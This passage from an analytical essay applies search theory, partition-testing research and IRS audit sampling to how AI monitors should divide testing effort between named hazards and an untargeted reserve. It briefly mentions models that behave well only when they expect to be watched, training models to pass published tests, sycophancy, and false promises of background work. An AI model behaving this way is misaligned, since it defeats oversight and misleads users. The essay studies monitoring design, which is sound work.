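Hamlet and Taylor varied the simulation in many ways, and random testing nearly always did at least 80% as well as partition testing. Making the inputs within each class more alike, which testers had thought was the purpose of partitioning, hardly helped. Partition testing gained more when random tests seldom reached the classes with high failure rates. In one such simulation, it found a failure 71% of the time, compared with 48% for random testing. They concluded that partitions help only by sending more tests to places where failures are likely.

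A small example shows how much depends on the suspicion being right. Suppose a program fails on ten of its 1,000 possible inputs, and the testers can run 20 tests. They suspect a class of 50 inputs, perhaps because a tired programmer wrote the code that handles them.

| How they use the 20 tests | Chance of finding a failure if all ten bad inputs are in the suspected class | Chance if all ten are elsewhere |
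|---|---|---|
| All 20 at random | 18% | 18% |
| 10 in the suspected class, 10 elsewhere | 89% | 10% |
| 1 in the suspected class, 19 elsewhere | 20% | 18% |

The second plan works very well if the suspicion is right but is clearly worse than random testing if it's wrong. It is still the better choice if the testers think the suspicion has more than about a one in ten chance of being right. The third plan divides the tests in proportion to the size of each class. It is never worse than random testing, but it gives up nearly all the benefit of a good suspicion.

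Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out mathematically when partition testing is effective. They proved that it does at least as well as random testing if all the classes are the same size and get the same number of tests, according to the summary in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 1995). Later work extended this result to classes of any size, provided that larger classes get proportionally more tests.

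*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) calls some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing incorrect. Tests on real programs haven't settled the matter. *Random Testing versus Partition Testing* (2011), a master's thesis, compared the two methods on Buddi, an open-source program. Partition testing exercised more of the code, but the thesis found no statistically significant difference in the rate of faults. One program is limited evidence, but the result fits Hamlet and Taylor's view that testing more of a program isn't the same as testing where the faults are.

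### What an all-clear means

Hamlet and Taylor also distinguish looking for failures from establishing confidence that a program works. If testers try one input from each of 100 classes and all the tests pass, they can be confident only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, they would need to run about 4.6 million random tests, drawn to resemble normal use, without a failure.

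Choosing the classes well doesn't close that gap. Once engineers fix the faults that targeted tests were designed to find, passing those tests provides little information about other faults. An AI developer that trains its model for a published test creates the same problem.

But random draws will usually miss a very rare danger, and this weakness matters more for AI. Hamlet and Taylor, who are otherwise very critical of partitions, consider them the only way to target rare, catastrophic failures, because testers can work backwards from the disaster to the inputs that might cause it. This resembles threat modelling, and it is the best support that the software research offers for named hazard domains.

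### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The IRS knows which returns it has received, and a software tester usually knows which inputs a program accepts, but nobody has a list of everything an AI model can do. Without one, a monitor can't say how likely any capability was to be tested, so it can't apply the weights that Adaptive Bin Sampling requires.

A monitor can define a smaller population, such as a catalogue of work tasks or last month's conversations. OpenAI did this when it simulated releases by replaying users' earlier chats. But a random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. The IRS has the same problem, since a sample of tax returns leaves out everyone who didn't file. GAO reports that the IRS has found no sufficiently reliable way to estimate the tax lost when companies don't file, and the IRS doesn't try to estimate the tax lost on illegal income.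 For AI monitors, most of the unmodeled threats may be outside the population they sample.

Tax examiners also have a clear idea of what they are looking for. They can compare a return with bank records and the law to arrive at an amount of money. Testers have no similar way to reach a definite answer about an odd result from an AI test, such as GPT-4o's voice imitation.

Even tax examiners miss a great deal. The underreporting they found in the NRP audits implied a gap of $145 billion a year in individual income tax. The IRS then estimated what the best examiner would have found in each case, which raised the figure to $278 billion. That adjustment can't account for anything that all the examiners miss. In a pilot study of people with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally found different problems than the usual examiners did in the same returns.

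If examiners with the documents in front of them overlook nearly half of a familiar kind of wrongdoing, AI testers will probably overlook more of an unfamiliar kind. Sampling more tasks at random wouldn't help, but having people from different professions read the same transcripts might, as it did in the pilot.

Software testers call a reliable way of judging results an *oracle*. Hamlet and Taylor thought that large-scale random testing was impractical without an automatic oracle, and that in most cases none existed. AI monitors now use judge models for this purpose, but if a judge model can't detect a hazard, running it on more transcripts won't reveal that hazard.

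The IRS can also take longer to produce useful estimates. It published those for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, six years after the last of those tax years, and they were still useful because people's compliance changes slowly. An AI developer may replace a model several times in six years. However, random tests burden innocent parties less in AI, because nobody suffers when a test finds only a harmless ability. More than half of the random audits in the simulation found almost nothing, and each would have put an honest taxpayer through a line-by-line examination.

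### What monitors can still use

The software results support concentrating tests where there is a real reason to expect danger, even a fairly weak one. Dividing a budget evenly among twenty headings because the list looks complete will probably work about as well as drawing tasks at random, and it takes extra time to draw up the headings.

Hamlet and Taylor suggest testing software harder if it has failed before, if somebody changed it late, or if a designer felt uneasy about it. Testers can apply these criteria without a theory of what the fault might be. AI monitors could likewise test harder for abilities that surprised testers in an earlier model or behaviour affected by a late change in training. GPT-4o's sycophantic update would have met two of the criteria, because it used a new training signal and some testers felt uneasy about it.

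Monitors can also use random tasks to correct their list of hazards, as the IRS uses random audits to correct its targeting. If testers keep finding trouble in a field that isn't on the list, the list needs to change. Finding none is weak evidence that the list is adequate for the kinds of task in the catalogue and the kinds of trouble the testers can recognise.

Where a catalogue exists, a monitor can combine random sampling with expert judgement. It could give riskier-looking items a higher chance of selection, record each item's chance and use those chances to weight the results. This would suit the 1,820 combinations from the EU Code's lists well. The monitor would test more of the worrying combinations and could still estimate how many of the 1,820 would cause trouble, though with a wide margin of error if it drew only 20.

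An untargeted reserve can be cut even when it is useful. The IRS shrank the NRP's random sample when money was short, although the sample trains its selection formula and supports its estimate of a tax gap worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The IRS also abandoned its old sampling method after tax year 2019, before it had the audit results that would show whether the new one was better. Staff cuts have since reached the agency's researchers too. The Washington Times (2026), citing a GAO audit, reports that in early 2025 the research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

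## How large the untargeted share should be

None of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study appears to give the size of a reserve, and no experiment has established the best size. A monitor can still work out which assumptions would justify a given share. Mathematicians have studied similar problems since the Second World War, when the US Navy had to decide where to search for submarines. Nobody has measured the quantities involved for AI monitoring, so the examples use made-up numbers.

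### Dividing a fixed budget

*The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) showed how to divide a limited search effort among places where a target might be. The work grew out of a confidential report for the Navy. Philip Morse, who had led the Navy's research group, later described Koopman's rule as the most important of the wartime search formulas (*Solution of the Retiring Search Problem*, 1977).

The rule depends on diminishing returns. In *Search Theory*, Morse (1974) describes a person looking for a book on unordered shelves. The person's eyes jump around, so they look at some spines twice and miss others. Morse found that people search 100 to 200 books a minute this way. At 150 a minute, someone facing 300 books has a 63% chance of finding the right one within two minutes, and another two minutes raises that only to 86%.

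These figures come from the formula 1 − e^(−ax), where *x* is the effort spent, *a* is the detection rate (here 0.5 per minute) and *e* is about 2.718.

A monitor can apply the formula to two pools of possible harm, one inside its named hazard domains and one outside them. If a pool contains a share *w* of all expected harm, a monitor that spends *x* on it will detect w × (1 − e^(−ax)) of the total. The monitor's aim is to maximize the sum of this quantity over the two pools.

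Suppose it has 100 units to spend. The named pool has 80% of the expected harm and a detection rate of 0.05, and the untargeted pool has 20% and a rate of 0.01. The best division follows in four steps:

1. The first unit spent on a pool detects about w × a. That is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the named pool and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for the untargeted one, so named testing starts out 20 times as productive.
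2. Named testing becomes less productive as the monitor spends more on it. It falls to the starting level of untargeted testing when e^(0.05x) = 20, which happens at x = 3.00 ÷ 0.05, or about 60 units. The first 60 units should therefore all go to the named pool.
3. From then on, the monitor should keep the two pools equally productive. Returns fall five times as fast in the named pool, so the untargeted pool should get five units for every one that goes to the named pool. The remaining 40 units divide into about 33 and 7.
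4. In total, the named pool gets about 67 units and the untargeted pool about 33.

This plan detects 82.8% of the expected harm, compared with 79.5% if all 100 units go to the named pool. A reserve of 10 units would detect 81.0%, one of 20 would detect 82.2%, and one of 50 would detect 81.3%. Reserving 20 units therefore adds 2.7 percentage points, and finding the exact optimum adds only 0.6 more.

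The best share itself is much more sensitive to the inputs.

| Change from the starting example | Best untargeted spending |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 100 |
| Untargeted detection rate falls from 0.01 to 0.002 | 8 of 100 |
| Untargeted share of harm falls from 20% to 5% | 7 of 100 |
| Named detection rate falls from 0.05 to 0.02 | 0 of 100 |
| Budget falls to 50 units | 0 of 50 |
| Budget rises to 200 units | 117 of 200 |

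The best untargeted share is zero when the last unit of the budget would do more good in the named pool than the first unit would do outside it. In the starting example, this happens if the untargeted detection rate is below about 0.0013 or the untargeted pool has less than about 3.3% of the expected harm.

Morse warns that a good search plan can leave some places out entirely, which people don't expect. In his example, the chances that a target is at each of four sites are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The searcher has one unit of effort, which would find the target 63% of the time if all of it were used at the right site. The best plan is to use about 0.6 at the first site, 0.4 at the second and none at the other two, although there is a 30% chance that the target is at one of them.

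In this calculation, a low detection rate in a named domain such as biological weapons is a reason to keep testing there, because 100 units wouldn't be enough to exhaust the named pool. The inconclusive laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues therefore supports concentration. Someone who wants a large reserve has to believe that more work on the named domains would reveal little.

That is more plausible when several monitors test the same model and share their results. If others have already spent 60 units on the named pool, a newcomer with 40 units should spend 33 outside it. A small institute that arrives late could therefore sensibly do mostly untargeted testing, though it should do none if it is working alone.

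*Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes the formula as fairly realistic in many military applications but with definite drawbacks in others. It probably suits laboratory trials poorly, because a monitor learns very little from the first tenth of a trial. If setting aside a reserve leaves too little money to finish the trial, the loss is greater than the formula implies.

A monitor can also spend money on improving its tests, which may be the best use of a reserve when untargeted testing works badly. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) studies a searcher who can divide effort between looking for an object and making it easier to detect. In its example, a ball is lost in a field, and it might be worthwhile to cut the grass before looking. In the version of the AI example where the untargeted detection rate is only 0.002, the monitor could spend up to about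 21 of its 100 units on raising the rate to 0.01 and still come out ahead in the first round. It would also keep the better method for later rounds.

### Returning to the same fields

Koopman's rule covers one search with a fixed budget, but monitors test the same fields again whenever a new model arrives. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers repeated searches for one wrongdoer in a large population. At an airport, for example, guards pick travellers at random for extra screening. They are more likely to pick those who seem riskier, but they keep no record of whom they have already screened.

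Suppose there are 24 fields and exactly one contains a hazard. Four of the fields each have a 20% chance of containing it, and the other twenty each have a 1% chance. A monitor tests one field at a time, chosen at random, and keeps no record of tests that find nothing. It always recognises the hazard when it tests the right field.

If the monitor draws each field in proportion to its risk, it finds a hazard no faster on average than if it draws all the fields equally often. Drawing in proportion to risk takes an average of 5 draws to find a hazard in one of the four risky fields and 100 to find one in any of the other twenty, so the overall average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24 draws. Drawing equally also takes 24 on average. As Press explains in a passage quoted in *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* (Schneier, 2009), the risk-based strategy "keeps retesting the same innocent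 individuals".

Vieira's *Sqrt-biased sampling* shows that a monitor needs the fewest draws on average to find a hazard when it samples each field in proportion to the square root of the chance that the hazard is there. If *p* is that chance and *q* is the share of draws that go to the field, the average number of draws is the sum of p ÷ q over all the fields. The smallest possible value of that sum is the square of the sum of all the √p.

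In the example, √0.2 is 0.447 and √0.01 is 0.1. The four risky fields have a combined weight of 4 × 0.447 = 1.79, and the other twenty have a weight of 20 × 0.1 = 2. The twenty therefore get 2 ÷ 3.79, or about 53%, of the draws, and the average search takes 3.79² = 14.4 draws.

A monitor that keeps track of what it has tested can do much better by testing each field once, starting with the most likely. The four risky fields contribute 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 2.0 tests to the average, and the other twenty contribute 0.01 × (5 + 6 + … + 24) = 2.9, for a total of 4.9.

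With the same beliefs about risk, a monitor might give the twenty unlikely fields more than half of its tests or leave them until last. Monitors do keep records, which seems to favor leaving them until last. *The mathematics of profiling* (2012) makes a similar objection to applying Press's result to hijackers. A hijacker has to get through security only once, so the guards are in effect checking tickets, and every ticket is new. Since they can't check the same ticket twice, the guards should start with the riskiest.

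Nobody can recall an AI model after its developer publishes the weights. If the monitor has time for only four tests before then, testing the four risky fields gives it an 80% chance of finding the hazard, compared with 34% for four draws with the square-root odds.

But most models have successors, which tend to keep their skills. If the monitor tests the same four fields in every release, a hazard in one of the other twenty could persist for years. The monitor's records also go out of date, because a new model may be dangerous in a field where the last one was harmless.

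Suppose new hazards appear at unpredictable times, with the same 20% and 1% odds for each field, and remain until somebody finds them. A monitor that tests a field at regular intervals will find a new hazard there after half an interval, on average. To minimize the average delay, it should again test each field in proportion to the square root of its risk, which means testing each risky field about every 8 or 9 tests and each of the others about every 38. The average delay is then 7.2 tests, half the 14.4 under random selection, because a regular schedule avoids long gaps between tests of the same field.

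This is probably the closest match to repeated monitoring of changing models. The square-root rule applies even though the monitor remembers everything, because the models keep changing. It supports testing unlikely fields fairly often, provided that hazards persist and a test requires about the same resources in every field. However, all twenty fields are named and have known odds, so the rule doesn't determine how often to look for hazards outside the listed fields.

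Unexpectedly, fields with unreliable tests should get more draws. If a test finds a hazard only with probability *s*, the best weight is √(p ÷ s). If tests in the twenty unlikely fields succeed one time in five, those fields' share of draws rises from 53% to 71%. In Koopman's calculation, by contrast, a fivefold fall in the detection rate cut untargeted spending from 33 units to 8.

The two results differ because the searchers have different goals. Press's searcher continues until the hazard turns up, so it must spend extra effort wherever the hazard is hard to find. Koopman's searcher wants to find as much as possible before the money runs out, so it gives up on places where success is unlikely. A company testing a model before a launch date is more like Koopman's searcher, while a public institute that studies successive models for years is more like Press's. Press shows that imperfect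 tests also reduce the advantage of keeping records, because even the best plan must then retest the same places.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Testers also need to know whether to continue a search that now finds little. Software engineers have the same question about fuzzers, which test software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reports that engineers want to know what it means when a fuzzer finds no bugs and when they can safely stop it.

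Testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to help decide how large the untargeted share should be. Suppose they run 500 probes of a model, sort the behaviour they see into kinds, and find that 12 kinds appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next probe will reveal a new kind is 12 ÷ 500, or 2.4%. At that rate, they can expect one new kind in about 42 further probes.

This works because any one of the 500 probes could have come last. The last probe reveals something new only if its kind appears in no other probe, which is true of 12 of the 500.

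*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to the fuzzer AFL, which ran for a week on a library that browsers use to read images. Each path through the program's code counted as a "kind". After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was less than 1 in a million. AFL had caused no crashes by then, and the 24-hour figure was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

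Without the estimate, an engineer could easily have concluded that the search was becoming more productive when it was running out of new paths to find. AFL displays the time since it last found a new path. At 12 hours this was 18 minutes, but at 24 hours it was only 31 seconds. A manager who judges a reserve by how recently it produced something could make the same mistake.

Testers can also estimate how many kinds they haven't seen, using a method Böhme borrows from ecologists, who count species in a forest this way. If 12 kinds appeared once and 4 appeared twice, the estimate is 12² ÷ (2 × 4) = 18 unseen kinds. Together these would account for about 2.4% of probes, so each would appear about once in 750 probes on average. *How Long Must I Test* reports that the number of inputs needed for each further discovery rises exponentially, because the remaining kinds are rare.

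These estimates apply only to the distribution the probes came from. Böhme points out that his estimates hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files and its ways of altering them. Similarly, testing a model on 500 ordinary questions in English can show what to expect from more such questions, but not what the model would do with access to a company's computers.

Forecasts can also fail when a search changes direction. AFL chooses new inputs partly based on what earlier ones revealed. Ten minutes into the run, it had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's method predicted that it would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes. It reached 83.3% because it had entered a new part of the program. Human experts who follow up their own discoveries may likewise find more than a forecast predicts.

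For AI models, the estimate also depends on how finely testers classify what they see. If they treated every odd reply as a separate kind, nearly every kind would appear only once, and the estimate would stay high however long they searched. It would fall quickly if they grouped all forms of dishonesty together. The 2.4% is a share of probes and doesn't measure harm, so the unseen kinds could include the most harmful one.

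A monitor can still use the estimate to decide where to direct its reserve next. If the chance of finding something new in ordinary conversations has dropped to one in several thousand, the monitor would probably find more by using the reserve on another language, another group of users or a model with tools. But that estimate alone doesn't justify cutting the reserve, since it shows only that one source of probes is nearly exhausted.

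### Unknown inputs

Koopman's rule is hard to apply to AI mainly because nobody knows the values of *w* and *a*. *On the nonexistence of a genuinely optimal solution to the search problem* (2023) explains that a searcher normally begins by marking out an area that the searcher is certain contains the target, then assigns probabilities to locations within it. A naval officer can do this with a chart, but a monitor has no equivalent for unmodeled threats.

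Monitors could roughly measure the detection rate by planting unusual faults in models and seeing how many the untargeted testers find. Suppose the testers spend 10 units on each of 30 such models and find the fault in three, a success rate of 10%. *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory* (Pierce, 1978) gives the formula for converting a success rate *q* into a detection rate per look, −ln(1 − q). Each look here is 10 units, so the detection rate is 0.105 per look, or about 0.01 per unit. The rate for real unmodeled threats is probably lower, because they may be stranger than the faults somebody thought to plant.

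The share of harm outside the list is much harder to estimate. There were too few incidents in 2025 and 2026, and severe harms are too rare, to give a reliable figure. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people's guesses will be too low.

A monitor that can assign odds to different values of *w* should use their weighted average. If it considers 5% and 20% equally likely, it should plan for 12.5%, which gives a reserve of 24 units.

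A monitor that can't assign odds could use *minimax regret*, which means choosing the plan whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. A plan's shortfall is how much worse it would do than the best plan for a given value of *w*. Suppose the monitor is sure only that at most half of the expected harm lies outside its list, and the detection rates are the same as in the starting example. The table shows each plan's shortfall in percentage points of expected harm.

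| Reserve | Shortfall if no harm lies outside the list | Shortfall if half does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0 | 16.2 |
| 20 units | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| 35 units | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 57 units | 11.0 | 0 |

The monitor would choose about 35 units, which limits its shortfall to a little over 3 points. This method appeals to people who distrust invented probabilities, but the monitor still has to invent a range. If the upper limit of that range were 20% instead of 50%, the method would give a reserve of about 17 units, so anyone who wants a larger reserve can get one by arguing for a higher limit.

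Plain minimax is more pessimistic, because the monitor prepares for an opponent who puts the danger wherever it is least likely to be found. Dambreville and Le Cadre (2001), in *Distribution of continuous search effort for the detection of a target*, turn to this approach because Koopman's depends on prior probabilities and doesn't allow for a target that reacts to the search. With the detection rates from the starting example, the monitor would have to be equally likely to find a hazard in either pool. It would put 83 units into the untargeted pool and 17 into the named one, for a 57% chance of detection in each.

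For most hazards, it would be a mistake to move most of the monitoring budget to untargeted testing, because testing for one hazard doesn't make another more likely. Testing a model's knowledge of biology, for example, doesn't make it better at fraud. The move makes more sense if a developer trains a model to fail published tests, or if a model behaves well wherever it expects to be watched. Even then, a monitor might do better to keep its test questions secret.

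### Correcting the estimate over time

A search that finds nothing should also change a monitor's estimate of where the remaining danger is, and Pierce gives the formula for updating the odds. Suppose a model contains exactly one hazard, with an 80% chance that it is in the named pool and a 20% chance that it is outside. The monitor spends 67 units on the named pool and 33 outside it, and finds nothing. The chance that the hazard was in the named pool and escaped detection is 0.8 × 0.036, or about 3%. The chance that it was outside and escaped is 0.2 × 0.716, or about 14%. There is therefore now an 83% chance that the hazard is outside the named pool.

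Finding no hazards in the named domains is therefore a reason to look elsewhere in the same model. That result is weaker evidence about the next model, which may have new abilities in biology or cyberattack.

This update assumes that the original 80% and 20% are correct, and an untargeted reserve can help a monitor check them. The earlier monitor, which is unsure whether the figure for the untargeted pool should be 5% or 20%, sets aside 24 units. These give it a 21% chance of finding a hazard in that pool if there is one. For each model it tests, its chance of a discovery is therefore about 4.3% if the true figure is 20% and about 1.1% if it is 5%.

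One confirmed discovery is four times as likely if the higher figure is correct, so after finding one, the monitor should consider the higher figure four times as probable as the lower one. This raises its average estimate of *w* from 12.5% to 17% and its next reserve from 24 units to 30.

Finding nothing barely changes the best reserve. It is still 24 units after one model without a discovery and falls only to 22 after ten in a row, because a monitor with a detection rate this low would usually find nothing under either figure. A manager who cancels a reserve after several empty rounds is therefore overreacting to weak evidence.

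A monitor without a reserve can't make even these small corrections. If its initial estimate for the untargeted pool is 3%, Koopman's rule gives a reserve of zero. The monitor will then find nothing outside its list, however wrong the estimate is, and the lack of findings may seem to confirm it.

Keeping a reserve of 5 units would avoid this, and even if the 3% is right, it would reduce detected harm by only about 0.04 percentage points. But 5 units would reveal only about one in twenty of the hazards in the untargeted pool, so a wrong estimate could go uncorrected for many years. Testers could learn faster by also counting milder surprises, such as the false promises of background work that OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations. They would then have to assume that fields with many mild surprises are also more likely to contain severe ones, which nobody has tested.
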